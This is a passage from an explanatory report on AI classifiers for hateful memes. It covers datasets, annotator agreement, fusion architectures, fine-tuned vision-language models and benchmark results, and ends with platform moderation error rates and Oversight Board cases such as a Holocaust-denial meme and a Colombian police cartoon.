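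Both MAMI and AHA-Memes supply text that OCR extracted from the images, so models that use it receive some reading errors. Neither dataset fully tests reading. For AHA-Memes, Kmainasi and colleagues discarded every meme in which their OCR software found no words, which removed the worst failures. They also used an AI model to provisionally label 71,000 memes, then used those labels to help choose 5,000 for people to label. This raised the share of hateful examples, but hate that the model failed to recognize is probably underrepresented. Unlike Hateful Memes, AHA-Memes kept slurs, and 341 of its 1,850 hateful memes have a slur label.

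### Does the surrounding post help?

M3 tests whether a model judges a meme better when it is also given the accompanying post. Xing and colleagues collected 3.8 million images with their posts from early 2024. Three VLMs proposed labels for the candidates left after filtering. Software accepted the labels when the models largely agreed, and people reviewed the rest. Three graduates then voted on the 3,179 memes that remained, and the researchers kept 2,455.

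The table shows how eight VLMs performed without being trained on the dataset. It gives each model's accuracy in classifying memes as hateful or not, and its macro-F1 in assigning hateful memes to categories such as race, religion and politics. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Accuracy, meme only | Accuracy, with post | Category macro-F1, meme only | Category macro-F1, with post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
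| LLaVA-v1.6 7B | 53.7 | 53.7 | 32.9 | 35.6 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 13B | 66.5 | 59.5 | 32.9 | 44.8 |
| GLM-4.1V 9B | 76.7 | 77.1 | 69.0 | 64.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 76.2 | 74.8 | 62.0 | 58.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 90.3 | 86.5 | 65.5 | 59.6 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 86.8 | 86.0 | 68.2 | 62.5 |
| GPT-4o | 86.3 | 85.5 | 60.9 | 53.4 |
| Gemini-3 | 67.0 | 73.4 | 64.6 | 59.7 |

When the models were given the post as well as the image, accuracy fell for five and rose for two. Two of the falls were under one point and may be due to chance. Gemini-3's accuracy rose the most. It had flagged few memes from the image alone, and adding the post raised its recall from 42% to 60% but lowered its precision from 93% to 86%. The smaller LLaVA model labeled every meme hateful in both settings, so its accuracy stayed the same.

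The category scores fell more consistently, for six of the eight models. Xing and colleagues conclude that current models struggle to combine a meme with its post. That may be right, but the drop could also come from how they made the labels. They included the post when they asked the three VLMs whether a meme was hateful, but told them to go by the content of the image when choosing a category. If the category labels mostly describe the image, a model that takes the post into account will sometimes disagree with them for good reason. The two models whose category scores rose were both versions of LLaVA, and their meme-only category results are identical on every measure, which looks like a copying error.

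Qwen2.5-VL 7B has the highest accuracy in the table, at 90.3%, but it was one of the three models that proposed the labels, so its score partly measures agreement with its own proposals.

### Separating rude tone from intolerant content

A single label for hate can mix up tone with content. Herrmann, Eder and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Hate*, relabeled 2,030 memes from the Hateful Memes dataset separately for incivility and intolerance. Incivility means a rude, disrespectful or dismissive tone. Intolerance means content that threatens democracy or pluralism, such as prejudice, threats of violence or stereotypes that dismiss a whole group.

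Rudeness and intolerance appeared together in 31% of the memes, while 13% were rude without being intolerant and 6% were intolerant in a civil tone. Facebook's original label matched the intolerance label on 89% of the memes, but it covered some kinds of intolerance much better than others. More than 90% of the memes that annotators marked as racist had the label "hateful", compared with only 35% of those that attacked the legitimacy of political opponents. The rate in the whole sample was also 35%, so the original label carries no information about political intolerance. This is a policy choice rather than a labeling mistake, because Facebook's definition does not protect political views. A platform with a broader policy would still be wrong to rely on scores from this dataset.

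The researchers then trained two open VLMs on different sets of labels. When they trained and tested on the original hate label, both models missed most of the harmful memes. When they trained and tested on intolerance, the models missed fewer and raised more false alarms:

| Model | Label used | Harmful memes missed | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | Hateful | 75% | 1% |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | Intolerant | 52% | 9% |
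| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Hateful | 58% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Intolerant | 36% | 9% |

Herrmann and colleagues take this as evidence that more detailed labels make models less likely to overlook harm, but the definition of a harmful meme changed along with the training, which weakens the comparison. In a fairer test, which scored the models on the original label throughout, training only on the new labels left LLaVA's accuracy at 73% and lowered Qwen's from 77% to 75%. Training on both the original and new labels raised accuracy to 76% for LLaVA and 82% for Qwen, which supports using the new labels in addition to the old one.

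LLaVA's 73% accuracy on the original label is less impressive than it sounds, because about 65% of the memes were harmless.

GPT-5.1, a general-purpose model that the researchers did not train on any of these memes, scored 80% on the original label, about as well as a smaller model trained for the task. It missed 17% of the hateful memes and wrongly flagged 22% of the harmless ones. That is far more false alarms than a platform could accept if it deleted everything the model flagged.

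### How far annotators agree

All these scores treat the labels as correct. Researchers check how consistent labels are by having several people label the same memes and computing a kappa score, which subtracts the agreement that would happen by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators each call half the memes hateful. If they chose at random, they would agree on 50% of the memes. If they actually agree on 84%, kappa is (0.84 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.68. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

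| Dataset | Question | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful Memes | Is it hateful? | 0.68 |
| HarMeme | How harmful is it? | 0.30 in a trial, 0.70 in the final round |
| MAMI | Is it misogynous? | 0.58 |
| MAMI | Which type of misogyny? | 0.34 |
| AHA-Memes | Is it hateful? | 0.91 |
| Relabeled Hateful Memes | Is it intolerant? | 0.78 between two experts, about 0.4 between an expert and a trained non-expert |

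Training makes a large difference to how much annotators agree. HarMeme's annotators agreed much more after practicing on 200 memes. AHA-Memes has the highest agreement score, and its three annotators went through several rounds of training while the researchers refined the guidelines. MAMI's labels came from crowdworkers. Herrmann and colleagues' two experts met to align their interpretations and then relabeled the disputed memes, which would raise their agreement even if neither had become a better judge. A high kappa means that the annotators applied a rule in the same way, but users or another company's moderators might apply it differently.

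The human accuracy of 84.7% on Hateful Memes is the score of trained non-experts, measured against labels that an expert had double-checked. A classifier could score higher by learning the experts' habits from thousands of such labels. How much higher depends on the mistakes and arbitrary choices in the labels. If 5% of the test labels were wrong under Facebook's own definition, a classifier that applied the definition perfectly would score 95%, and one that scored 98% would have to be reproducing some of the mistakes.

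Datasets also make the task look more clear-cut than it is, because their builders often drop memes that people cannot agree on. Facebook dropped memes its experts disagreed on, and Xing and colleagues dropped those that remained ambiguous after review. A platform still has to decide what to do with such memes when users post them.

Agreement falls further when annotators come from different countries. For *Multi3Hate*, Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher (2024) produced versions of 300 memes in English, German, Spanish, Hindi and Mandarin. At least five native speakers in or from each of the United States, Germany, Mexico, India and China labeled every meme, and the majority decided that country's label. On average, the labels from two countries matched on 74% of the memes. The match was 78% for the United States and Germany, and 67% for the United States and India.

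Not all of this disagreement is cultural. When the researchers formed random groups of five annotators from all the countries, two groups agreed only 79% of the time. But people with ties to both the United States and India examined the memes on which those countries differed, and they attributed the differences mostly to social norms, history and sensitivity about minorities. They attributed only 5% to language errors.

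All five countries agreed on the label for 44% of the memes, four agreed on 30%, and only three agreed on 26%. A system that gives each meme one label worldwide would do best by always choosing the majority label, which would match 100%, 80% and 60% of the national labels in these three groups. Its average accuracy across the countries would therefore be at most 0.44 × 100% + 0.30 × 80% + 0.26 × 60%, or roughly 84%, even if it interpreted every meme correctly.

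The models that Bui and colleagues tested usually gave answers closest to the American labels, rather than to the view of most countries. This was true in 42 of the 50 combinations of model, language and type of input that they tried with English prompts. Prompting the models in another country's main language made little difference. On average, the best model matched 76% of the American labels and 63% of the Indian ones.

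## How do classifiers combine picture and words, and how well do they do?

Fusion is the step in which a classifier combines information from the picture and the words. Early classifiers often did this last, after scoring the picture and the words separately. Newer ones usually combine the two much earlier, and some also learn background facts about the people and events that memes refer to. The best published systems now score above 80% on the standard test sets, but many classifiers do little better than guessing on memes unlike those in their training data.

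### Averaging two scores

The simplest design is late fusion. One network scores how likely the picture is to be hateful, another does the same for the words, and the classifier averages the two scores. Kiela and colleagues built their late-fusion model this way, and it barely beat a model that used only the words.

Take the skunk with the caption "love the way you smell today". Suppose the picture scores 0.1, the words score 0.2, and the classifier flags anything that scores 0.5 or more:

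(0.1 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.15

The classifier lets the meme through because both scores are below the threshold, and their average can't be higher than the larger score. Giving the words more weight doesn't change this. A threshold low enough to catch both the skunk and the tumbleweed memes would also wrongly flag at least one of the memes made by swapping their pictures.

A classifier can instead join the two networks' features, the long lists of numbers each network computes before it gives a score. A small additional network takes both lists and can learn that a particular combination is hateful. In Kiela and colleagues' tests, this design had an AUROC of 67.8%, slightly below the 69.0% for words alone. One likely reason is that the picture network summarizes the image without using the caption, so it may discard the detail the joke depends on.

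### Processing picture and words together

Early fusion lets the picture and the words influence each other from the first layers of a single model. *Detecting Hate Speech in Memes Using Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches* (Velioglu and Rose, 2020) describes one such model, VisualBERT. An object detector picks out 100 regions of the picture and describes each with 2,048 numbers. The model converts each description into a vector of 768 numbers, the same length as the vectors that represent the words.

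All the vectors then pass through a series of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates every vector with a weighted mix of the others, and the weights depend on the vectors themselves. A skunk in one region of the image can therefore change the vector for the word "smell" before the model classifies the meme. The last step turns a single output vector into a probability that the meme is hateful.

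Early-fusion models did best in Kiela and colleagues' tests, and they dominated Facebook's 2020 competition. DrivenData, which ran the contest, reports in its summary, *Hateful Memes*, that the top five entries had AUROC scores of 0.79 to 0.84 on the new test set. Velioglu and Rose came third by taking a vote among 27 versions of VisualBERT.

The winning entry, described in *Enhance Multimodal Transformer With External Label And In-Domain Pretrain* (Zhu, 2020), combined four kinds of early-fusion model. Zhu explains that many memes depend on knowledge that a model cannot learn from a few thousand examples. Zhu therefore added labels from a Google service that identifies events and celebrities in pictures, and from a classifier that estimates people's race and gender. The labels improved two of the models, but others barely changed or got worse.

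Another entry reached an AUROC of 0.923 by exploiting the way Facebook had built the dataset. Zhong (2020), in *Classification of Multimodal Hate Speech*, grouped memes that shared a picture or a caption. If a meme shared its picture with one meme and its caption with another, it was almost always hateful, and the other two were benign confounders. Such groups made up about 40% of the validation set, and this rule was right for about 98% of the memes in them. The rule would be useless on a real platform, where hateful memes are not posted together with their confounders.

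Zhong calls this the winning solution, but Facebook AI's *hateful memes challenge winners* ranks Zhu first. Kirk and colleagues probably meant Zhong's system when they wrote that the competition's winner had exploited a statistical bias.

### Classifiers built on CLIP

Many later classifiers start from CLIP, a model that learned from 400 million pictures and their captions. CLIP has one network for pictures and another for text, and in a common version each produces a vector of 512 numbers. Training makes the vectors of a picture and its own caption point in similar directions, and pushes mismatched pairs apart. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the vectors:

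similarity = (v · w) / (|v| × |w|)

Here v is the picture's vector and w is the caption's. Because both vectors are in the same space, a small classifier can compare a picture with a caption without learning from scratch how the two relate.

However, the similarity between a picture and its caption is not enough to identify hate. Zhu observed that a caption that simply describes its picture is probably harmless, while a mismatch may be hateful or just hard to interpret. When Zhu adapted a different model by starting from its ability to detect mismatches, AUROC on the validation set rose only from 0.765 to 0.778.

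Guo, Zhang and Zeng (2026), in *GatedCLIP*, tested how much a very small classifier could add. They left CLIP unchanged and trained about 350,000 new parameters, equal to 0.2% of CLIP's own. Two small networks shorten the vectors to 128 numbers each. A third, called a gate, looks at both and chooses a number g between 0 and 1:

combined vector = g × picture vector + (1 − g) × word vector

A final network classifies the combined vector. The gate gave the picture an average weight of 0.68 when the hate was mainly visual and 0.35 when it was mainly in the words.

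GatedCLIP had an AUROC of 0.66 on the 500 memes in the Hateful Memes validation set. Guo and colleagues compare this with 0.49 for a baseline that averages CLIP's picture and text vectors and applies a single linear layer. This baseline is mathematically equivalent to late fusion, because applying a linear layer to the average gives the same result as scoring the picture and the words separately and averaging the scores. It therefore cannot account for how the picture and words combine either.

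A better comparison is with Kiela and colleagues' text-only model, which scored 0.65 on the same validation set, so the gate may have added almost nothing to what a good text model gets from the caption. Guo and colleagues also used the validation set to decide when to stop training, which tends to make scores slightly higher than they would be on new memes. GatedCLIP's advantage is that it needs little computing power. It trains in about 40 minutes on one graphics processor and handles more than 100 memes a second.

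### Fine-tuned vision-language models

A VLM cuts the picture into small squares and turns each one into a vector. For example, a 336 × 336 pixel picture cut into 14 × 14 pixel squares gives 24 × 24 = 576 vectors. The model processes these together with a prompt, which may contain a definition of hate speech and the text extracted from the meme. It then computes a probability for every possible next word. If the prompt asks whether the meme is hateful, the classifier compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no".

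Fine-tuning continues a model's training on labeled memes to make the correct answer more probable. In *Learn Before You Judge*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open VLM with 7 billion parameters, on Hateful Memes. Fine-tuning on the correct labels raised its macro-F1 from 60.2% to 75.2%. That is close to the 75.8% they report for ALARM, a system that learns without human labels but uses a model ten times as large.

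### Learning background knowledge

Even a fine-tuned model can miss a reference to an event or a person. Xu and colleagues designed ProKDA to teach a VLM such background before it learns to classify. For each training meme, one AI model writes one or two search queries and retrieves text from Wikipedia. Another explains what the words convey, what the picture conveys and what they mean together. The VLM then goes through three stages of training:

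1. It learns to write the correct label with the background explanation.
2. It learns to give only a yes or no verdict.
3. It trains again on memes for which its confidence was low, below 60% for the 7-billion-parameter version.

The last stage uses a method called direct preference optimization, which compares the right answer with the wrong one:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(P(right) / P₀(right)) − log(P(wrong) / P₀(wrong))])

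P₀ is the probability the model assigned to an answer before this stage, and P is the probability it assigns now. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls the strength of the preference. The loss falls as the right answer gains probability relative to the wrong one.

The table shows macro-F1, in percent, for several systems built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. PrideMM is a set of memes about LGBTQ+ issues.

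| System | Hateful Memes | MAMI | PrideMM |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 60.2 | 47.3 | 51.1 |
| Trained to explain, then decide | 70.9 | 74.3 | 76.5 |
| Trained to decide directly | 75.2 | 78.4 | 77.7 |
| ExPO-HM | 81.1 | 82.3 | 78.7 |
| ProKDA | 83.4 | 83.1 | 80.3 |

On Hateful Memes, teaching the classifier background knowledge before teaching it yes-or-no verdicts raised accuracy from 75.6% to 81.9%, and the final stage raised it to 83.5%.

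Training a model to explain a meme before classifying it lowered its scores on all three datasets. Xu and colleagues conclude that learning to explain interferes with learning to classify. But ExPO-HM also explains first, and it beat direct training on all three. Its developers rewarded good reasoning instead of only having the model imitate written explanations, so the training method may matter more than the order of the steps.

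ProKDA searches Wikipedia only while its developers prepare the training data. The model that writes the search queries is given the correct label, which nobody has for a new post. For a new meme, ProKDA relies on what it learned in training. Zhu had warned that new memes appear every few days or weeks, so a system like this would need regular retraining.

ProKDA can also produce explanations for moderators. Human raters scored the soundness of its explanations at 3.67 out of 5, compared with 2.14 for the original model. Because ProKDA learned to decide without explaining first, its explanations may not describe how it reached its decisions.

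Older models have given clearly wrong reasons for correct verdicts. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chowdhury, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes a racist meme that GPT-4o mini correctly labeled hateful, but its explanation left out the hateful phrase and cited a harmless part of the format as the problem. LLaVA-7B correctly flagged a misogynistic meme, but its explanation quoted words that were not in the meme.

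### Harm that exists only in the combination

When a model misjudges a real meme, it is hard to tell whether it failed to combine the picture and words or did not recognize a reference. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (Saha, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with MuPHI, a test dataset that requires little outside knowledge. It has 1,630 computer-generated pictures with captions, of which 659 are harmful. In one example, the caption "look like a million bucks" appears over a machine producing banknotes, which suggests counterfeiting. Replacing the caption with a harmless one creates a benign confounder.

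Without special prompting, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a macro-F1 of 81.1% on MuPHI, while six open models scored between 45.9% and 67.3%. When asked to describe the picture and the words separately before considering them together, the open models gained 17.5 points on average, while GPT-5.5 lost 3.4. Unlike GPT-5.5, the open models had been flagging too many harmless images.

The open models could usually recognize what was pictured and read the words. An AI grader judged that, on a sample of 96 images, at least 87.5% of their explanations described the picture and the words adequately, but only 52% to 76% adequately explained why the combination was harmful. One model correctly described both the banknotes and the idiom in the banknote machine image, then called the image a harmless joke about money.

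Pairs of harmful and harmless images are a stricter test than single images. A model that calls everything harmful labels half the images correctly but never gets a whole pair right. When the researchers compared models and prompts, the best result was 35% of pairs fully correct on MuPHI and 25% on Hateful Memes.

### Does training on one dataset help with another?

Saha and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on one dataset at a time and tested each version on all four. Harm-C and Harm-P are the COVID-19 and political parts of the extended HarMeme. The figures are macro-F1, in percent.

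| Trained on | Tested on MuPHI | Tested on Hateful Memes | Tested on Harm-C | Tested on Harm-P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuPHI | 91.6 | 58.7 | 66.0 | 54.1 |
| Hateful Memes | 74.8 | 62.1 | 58.6 | 59.1 |
| Harm-C | 74.5 | 64.7 | 76.9 | 48.9 |
| Harm-P | 78.0 | 54.1 | 55.6 | 64.2 |

The scores for Hateful Memes are far below those that Xu and colleagues report for the same VLM. The two teams trained it differently and may have used different test memes, so their results are not comparable.

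Saha and colleagues measure transfer by how far a model's score falls when it is tested on another dataset, but the score can also fall because that dataset is harder. Comparing versions of the model on the same test set is safer. On MuPHI, Harm-C and Harm-P, the version trained on the matching dataset beat the next best by 5 to 14 points. On Hateful Memes, the version trained on Harm-C did slightly better than the one trained on Hateful Memes itself.

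Part of MuPHI's high score may come from its captions. An AI model wrote most of the harmless ones as short, positive phrases, while the harmful ones came from an older collection. A classifier could learn to recognize the cheerful style without using the picture.

To improve transfer, the researchers rewarded the model for its reasoning as well as its verdict. The model gained 1 point for a correct verdict and lost 1 for a wrong one. A separate language model added to the reward if the reasoning connected evidence from the picture with evidence from the words. The researchers tried this on three VLMs, and with training data from MuPHI, Harm-C or Harm-P, scores improved in all 27 tests on other datasets, by an average of 2.5 points.

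Training on Hateful Memes, by contrast, raised scores on that dataset by 8.9 points on average but lowered scores on the others in seven of nine tests. Saha and colleagues suggest that inconsistent labels in Hateful Memes may be the cause. This is plausible, since Zhong reports that about 10% of the dataset's training labels changed between the two phases of the 2020 competition.

### FBHM: the same meme aimed at ten groups

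In most datasets, the target of a meme and the type of joke vary together, so it is hard to tell which one confused a classifier. *FBHM* (Bhaskar, Rizwan and colleagues, 2026) separates the two. It starts with 500 base memes covering 25 rhetorical devices and has ten versions of each, which differ only in the group they concern: Muslims, Jews, Black people, White people, women, men, transgender people, gay people, immigrants or disabled people.

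The devices fall into five families:

- different kinds of picture, such as depictions of violence
- disguised words, including unusual lettering and coded names for groups
- visual metaphors and complicated layouts
- sarcasm and other meanings that the reader has to infer
- harmless contrasts, including replies to hate

Four researchers wrote and labeled the memes, choosing structures that existing models tended to misjudge. Two of the researchers independently classified all the base memes, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.84. The test set has 4,500 memes, two thirds of them hateful. The other 500, from 50 base memes, are for adapting models.

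The researchers tested three open VLMs before and after fine-tuning on Hateful Memes or MAMI. They also tested two small OpenAI models and U-CoT+, Pan's system, which converts a meme into a written description. The table gives macro-F1 in percent. The last column shows the effect of steering, which adjusts a model using the 500 spare memes.

| Model | Hateful Memes | MAMI | FBHM | FBHM with steering |
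|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3, original | 68.3 | 78.6 | 46.0 | 72.8 |
| Qwen-3, trained on Hateful Memes | 74.1 | 74.1 | 45.5 | 74.5 |
| Qwen-3, trained on MAMI | 70.2 | 80.2 | 46.8 | 75.4 |
| Pixtral, original | 58.7 | 63.8 | 41.5 | 58.1 |
| Pixtral, trained on Hateful Memes | 54.3 | 71.1 | 41.4 | 58.8 |
| Pixtral, trained on MAMI | 53.9 | 72.8 | 42.8 | 71.6 |
| InternVL-3.5, original | 64.9 | 74.1 | 46.8 | 52.5 |
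| InternVL-3.5, trained on Hateful Memes | 73.1 | 71.9 | 45.4 | 56.6 |
| InternVL-3.5, trained on MAMI | 63.6 | 77.7 | 46.1 | 51.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70.0 | 81.8 | 52.4 | not tested |
| GPT-5-mini | 73.6 | 84.8 | 50.2 | not tested |
| U-CoT+ | 73.4 | 79.9 | 48.4 | not tested |

Two thirds of the FBHM test memes are hateful, so flipping a coin would score about 49% and flagging everything would score 40%. Pixtral's results are close to those of a model that flags everything.

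The original Qwen-3 classified 54.8% of the memes correctly. That accuracy and its macro-F1 imply that it flagged harmless memes more often (about 78%) than hateful ones (about 71%). GPT-5-mini flagged about 74% of the hateful memes and 73% of the harmless ones, so its verdicts gave almost no information about which memes were hateful. Adding 32 labeled examples to its prompt raised its macro-F1 only from 50.2% to 52.7%. Bhaskar and colleagues did not test larger or newer models such as GPT-5.5, which might do better.

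The disguised-text family caused both false alarms and missed hateful memes. Qwen-3 and GPT-5-mini flagged many harmless memes with irregular capitals or fonts, and these were GPT-5-mini's largest group of similar false alarms. Qwen-3 also missed hateful memes that referred to a group by a code or formula. Bhaskar and colleagues believe that unusual lettering disrupts the harmless part of a sentence while leaving the group's name readable. The models might instead have learned that people often use such lettering to avoid filters. The experiment did not separate reading errors from judging errors, so it does not show which explanation is right.

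Lettering errors were not the main reason for GPT-5-mini's low score. The largest group of them contained only 39 of the nearly 1,900 memes it misjudged. In a separate check of steered Qwen-3, a human reviewer rated 63% of the disguised-text errors as hard for people too.

### How steering works

Steering leaves the model's own parameters unchanged. It adds a learned vector to the model's internal numbers at every layer:

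new values = old values + c × α × v

The vector v sets the direction of the change, α sets its size at that layer, and c sets the overall strength. The researchers trained the vectors both to imitate the model's answers when its prompt contained 32 labeled examples and to give the correct label. Training on the correct labels probably contributed most to the vectors' accuracy, because Qwen-3 scored only 48.7% with those examples in its prompt.

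Steering raised Qwen-3's three scores to between 72.8% and 75.4%, with gains for all ten target groups. With steering, the original model flagged about 83% of the hateful memes and 38% of the harmless ones. This is much better, but the false positive rate is still very high for a platform. The method worked less well on Pixtral and InternVL-3.5, with only one of their six versions scoring above 60%.

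The researchers also tried ordinary fine-tuning on the same 500 memes, but it hardly changed the FBHM scores, which they attribute to the small number of examples. But after this training, all three versions of Qwen-3 scored within a point of the original model on Hateful Memes, even the one that had previously scored 74.1%. The new training seems to have started from the original model each time, so the comparison may understate how well fine-tuning works.

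### Shortcuts or different labels?

Bhaskar and colleagues say their results prove that models learn shortcuts from particular datasets instead of learning to reason about memes. This is partly convincing, because FBHM's harmless memes often contain hostile words, for example when replying to hate, while many of its hateful memes sound friendly. A model that relies on individual words would make exactly the mistakes that Qwen-3 made.

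The results do not show that it learned this habit from Hateful Memes or MAMI, though, since the original Qwen-3 did just as badly as the two fine-tuned versions. Fine-tuning on Hateful Memes raised its score on that dataset by almost 6 points and left its FBHM score about the same. The scores are also low partly because the researchers chose structures that models tend to get wrong.

Another explanation is that the datasets apply different standards. Bhaskar and colleagues gave the models nearly the same definition of hate speech that Facebook had used for Hateful Memes, so the difference there may lie in how annotators applied it. One meme labeled hateful in that dataset jokes about women going shopping and buying yet another tote bag. GPT-5-mini missed 42 memes in this group. The joke relies on a stereotype, but Facebook's definition requires dehumanizing or violent speech, a claim of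 inferiority or a call for exclusion, so reasonable annotators could decide that the joke does not qualify. The mismatch is greater for models trained on MAMI, which covers only misogyny.

The success of steering also suggests that the labels matter. Fifty base memes seem too few to teach a model a general ability to combine pictures and words, but they could teach it FBHM's threshold for harmful content and which formats are usually harmless. A general ability should also have raised scores on Hateful Memes substantially, but for the three versions of Qwen-3 they rose by only 1.5 to 2.6 points.

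Different labeling standards cannot fully explain the low scores. A reviewer checked 200 FBHM labels and agreed with 94% of them, so most are not controversial, and few policies would treat a reply to hate as hate. Most likely, the models rely too much on hostile words and group names, whichever dataset they train on, and differences in labeling lower their scores further. Researchers could measure the effect of labeling by having annotators trained on Facebook's guidelines relabel FBHM, then scoring the same models against the new labels.

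## How often do deployed platform systems get it wrong?

Large platforms remove some harmless posts and leave some harmful ones up. Meta estimates that about 9% of the content it acted against on Facebook in mid-2026 had not broken its rules. Outsiders know much less about the harmful posts that platforms miss. The companies' reports also do not give separate figures for text in images.

### Why most flags can be wrong

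In the first section's example, most of the filter's flags were mistakes because harm was rare. A better filter, with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, still has this problem if one image in 1,000 is harmful. Out of a million images, it catches 900 of the 1,000 harmful ones and wrongly flags 9,990 harmless ones:

precision = 900 / (900 + 9,990) = 8.3%

Each correct flag comes with about 11 false ones.

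A company could send every flagged image to a human reviewer, but the numbers are enormous. At a billion images a day, the volume Facebook reported for Rosetta in 2018, this filter would flag almost 11 million a day. To delete images automatically without so many mistakes, the company has to raise the threshold, and the filter then misses more harm. These invented figures show the trade-off for a million images:

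| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 0.005% |
| Harmful images caught | 900 | 400 |
| Harmful images missed | 100 | 600 |
| Harmless images flagged | 9,990 | 50 |
| Precision | 8% | 89% |

The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* describes how Meta temporarily lowered these thresholds for posts from Israel and Gaza after the war began in 2023. The change covered classifiers for hate speech, graphic violence, incitement and bullying. As a result, Meta missed fewer violations but also removed a great deal of harmless content about the war.

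### Why a high proactive rate says little about recall

Companies often publish the share of harmful content that they found before anyone complained. Meta calculates this "proactive rate" for hateful conduct in its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* using only the violating content it acted on, so the rate leaves out every violation that Meta never acted on.

Suppose users post 1,000 harmful images. The company removes 100 of them, 95 found by its software and 5 reported by users, and the other 900 stay up. The proactive rate is 95 out of 100, or 95%, while the software's recall is 95 out of 1,000, or 9.5%. If users stopped reporting images, the proactive rate would rise to 100% without the software catching anything more. Wrongly rejecting a user's report doesn't lower the rate, because the rate only counts posts the company acts on.

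Social Media Today reports that TikTok's automated systems dealt with 93.8% of violating content without human review in the second half of 2025. This figure has the same problem, because it can only cover violations that TikTok identified.

To estimate how much a filter misses, a company has to check content that the filter did not flag. Meta does something close to this when it estimates prevalence from a sample of views, but rare harm requires a very large sample. For a simple random sample, the number of items that people must label is roughly:

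n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / m²

Here p is the share being estimated and m is the margin of error at 95% confidence. Estimating a precision of 91% to within 1 percentage point takes about 3,100 removed posts. Estimating a prevalence of 0.1% to within 0.01 percentage points takes about 384,000 views. Companies can reduce the number of views needed by sampling suspicious posts more heavily, but measuring missed harm still takes much more work than measuring wrong removals.

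Prevalence measures how much harmful content people still see after moderation. It can fall because a filter improved or because users posted less harmful content, so it doesn't measure recall either.

### The Holocaust denial meme

Three Oversight Board cases show how mistakes in moderating text in images happen. The Board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta, but its wider recommendations do not.

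The Oversight Board's *Holocaust Denial* (2024) concerns a meme that an Instagram user with about 10,000 followers posted on 8 September 2020. It showed Squidward, from the children's cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*, with a speech bubble titled "Fun Facts About The Holocaust". The text used supposed population figures to argue that the Nazis could not have murdered six million Jews. It also claimed that the chimneys at Auschwitz were built after the war and that world leaders had left the Holocaust out of their memoirs.

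Users reported the meme for hate speech six times, four of them before Meta explicitly banned Holocaust denial on 12 October 2020. Automated systems handled four of the six reports. They either classified the meme as acceptable or closed the report under rules that Meta had introduced early in the COVID-19 pandemic to reduce reviewers' workload. Human reviewers handled the other two, on 7 October 2020 and 25 May 2023, and left the meme up both times. The user who had reported it in May 2023 appealed, but an automated system closed the appeal. The user then appealed to the Board, and Meta removed the meme after the Board selected the case.

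Meta and the Board disagree about how many of these decisions were wrong. Meta told the Board that before the ban, its rules allowed Holocaust denial unless the post also broke another rule. The Board thought the meme had already broken a rule against mocking the victims of hate crimes. Either way, both reports made after the ban should have led to its removal.

The main failure here was in judging the meme. Its text was in legible English, yet a reviewer approved it more than two years after the ban. Meta did not require reviewers to record why they left a post up, so the Board could not find out what went wrong. It is also unclear whether Meta's software misread the words, misjudged them or closed reports without assessing the meme.

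When the Board asked Meta how effectively it removed Holocaust denial, Meta had no data. Its reviewers labeled such posts only as "hate speech". The Board recommended more detailed labels, including for posts wrongly removed as Holocaust denial, and asked for a first analysis of how accurately Meta enforced the ban.

Meta agreed to part of this. In its *Holocaust Denial Post*, Meta said it would keep measuring accuracy for "harmful stereotypes", a broader category that includes Holocaust denial, because using one label for the category improved its classifiers. It also promised to analyze Holocaust denial in selected markets and share the results with the Board.

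The Board had also asked whether the pandemic rules were still in force. Meta replied that it had since changed the system and kept the old name only because renaming it was technically difficult. If so, the user's appeal was closed by Meta's ordinary system rather than by an emergency measure left over from the pandemic.

### The Colombian police cartoon

In the second case, Meta removed a harmless image many times. In September 2020, during protests after a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon based on the crest of the national police. It showed three officers beating a person on the ground, with the words "Bolillo y Pata", or "Baton and Kick". A reviewer mistakenly put the image in a matching bank for criminal organizations, and in January 2022 Meta's software removed the user's post.

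The post had three views at the time, and nobody had reported it. The user appealed, but Meta upheld the removal under a different policy, on violence and incitement. Meta later accepted that neither policy applied.

According to the Oversight Board, 215 people appealed after Meta removed their copies of the cartoon, and 210 won. The cartoon broke no rule, so the other five should have won too. The user who went to the Board was presumably one of those five. People who did not appeal got their posts back only after the Board took the case. Meta told the Board how many copies it had removed in total but barred it from publishing the figure, saying the number did not accurately reflect the quality of the matching system.

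Nobody at Meta judged the Holocaust denial meme correctly until the Board intervened. Reviewers judged the cartoon correctly in 210 appeals, but each successful appeal restored only one post and left the image in the bank. The appeals also triggered an alert to Meta's engineers, but the image was still there when the Board contacted the company a month later.

The Board asked Meta to publish how often it wrongly put harmless images in banks, broken down by policy. It also wanted a time limit for removing those images from the banks and an automatic review of images with many successful appeals. Meta was monitoring individual banks at the time, but it did not measure accuracy across all its banks or across all the banks under one policy.

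In *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, Meta said that some established banks already picked out images with high appeal rates within 48 hours for possible review. It declined to publish the error rates, arguing that figures for individual banks could mislead because a later step in moderation may correct an earlier mistake. The cartoon case gives this argument little support, because the later step was the appeal, which helped only people who complained.

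### The breast cancer post

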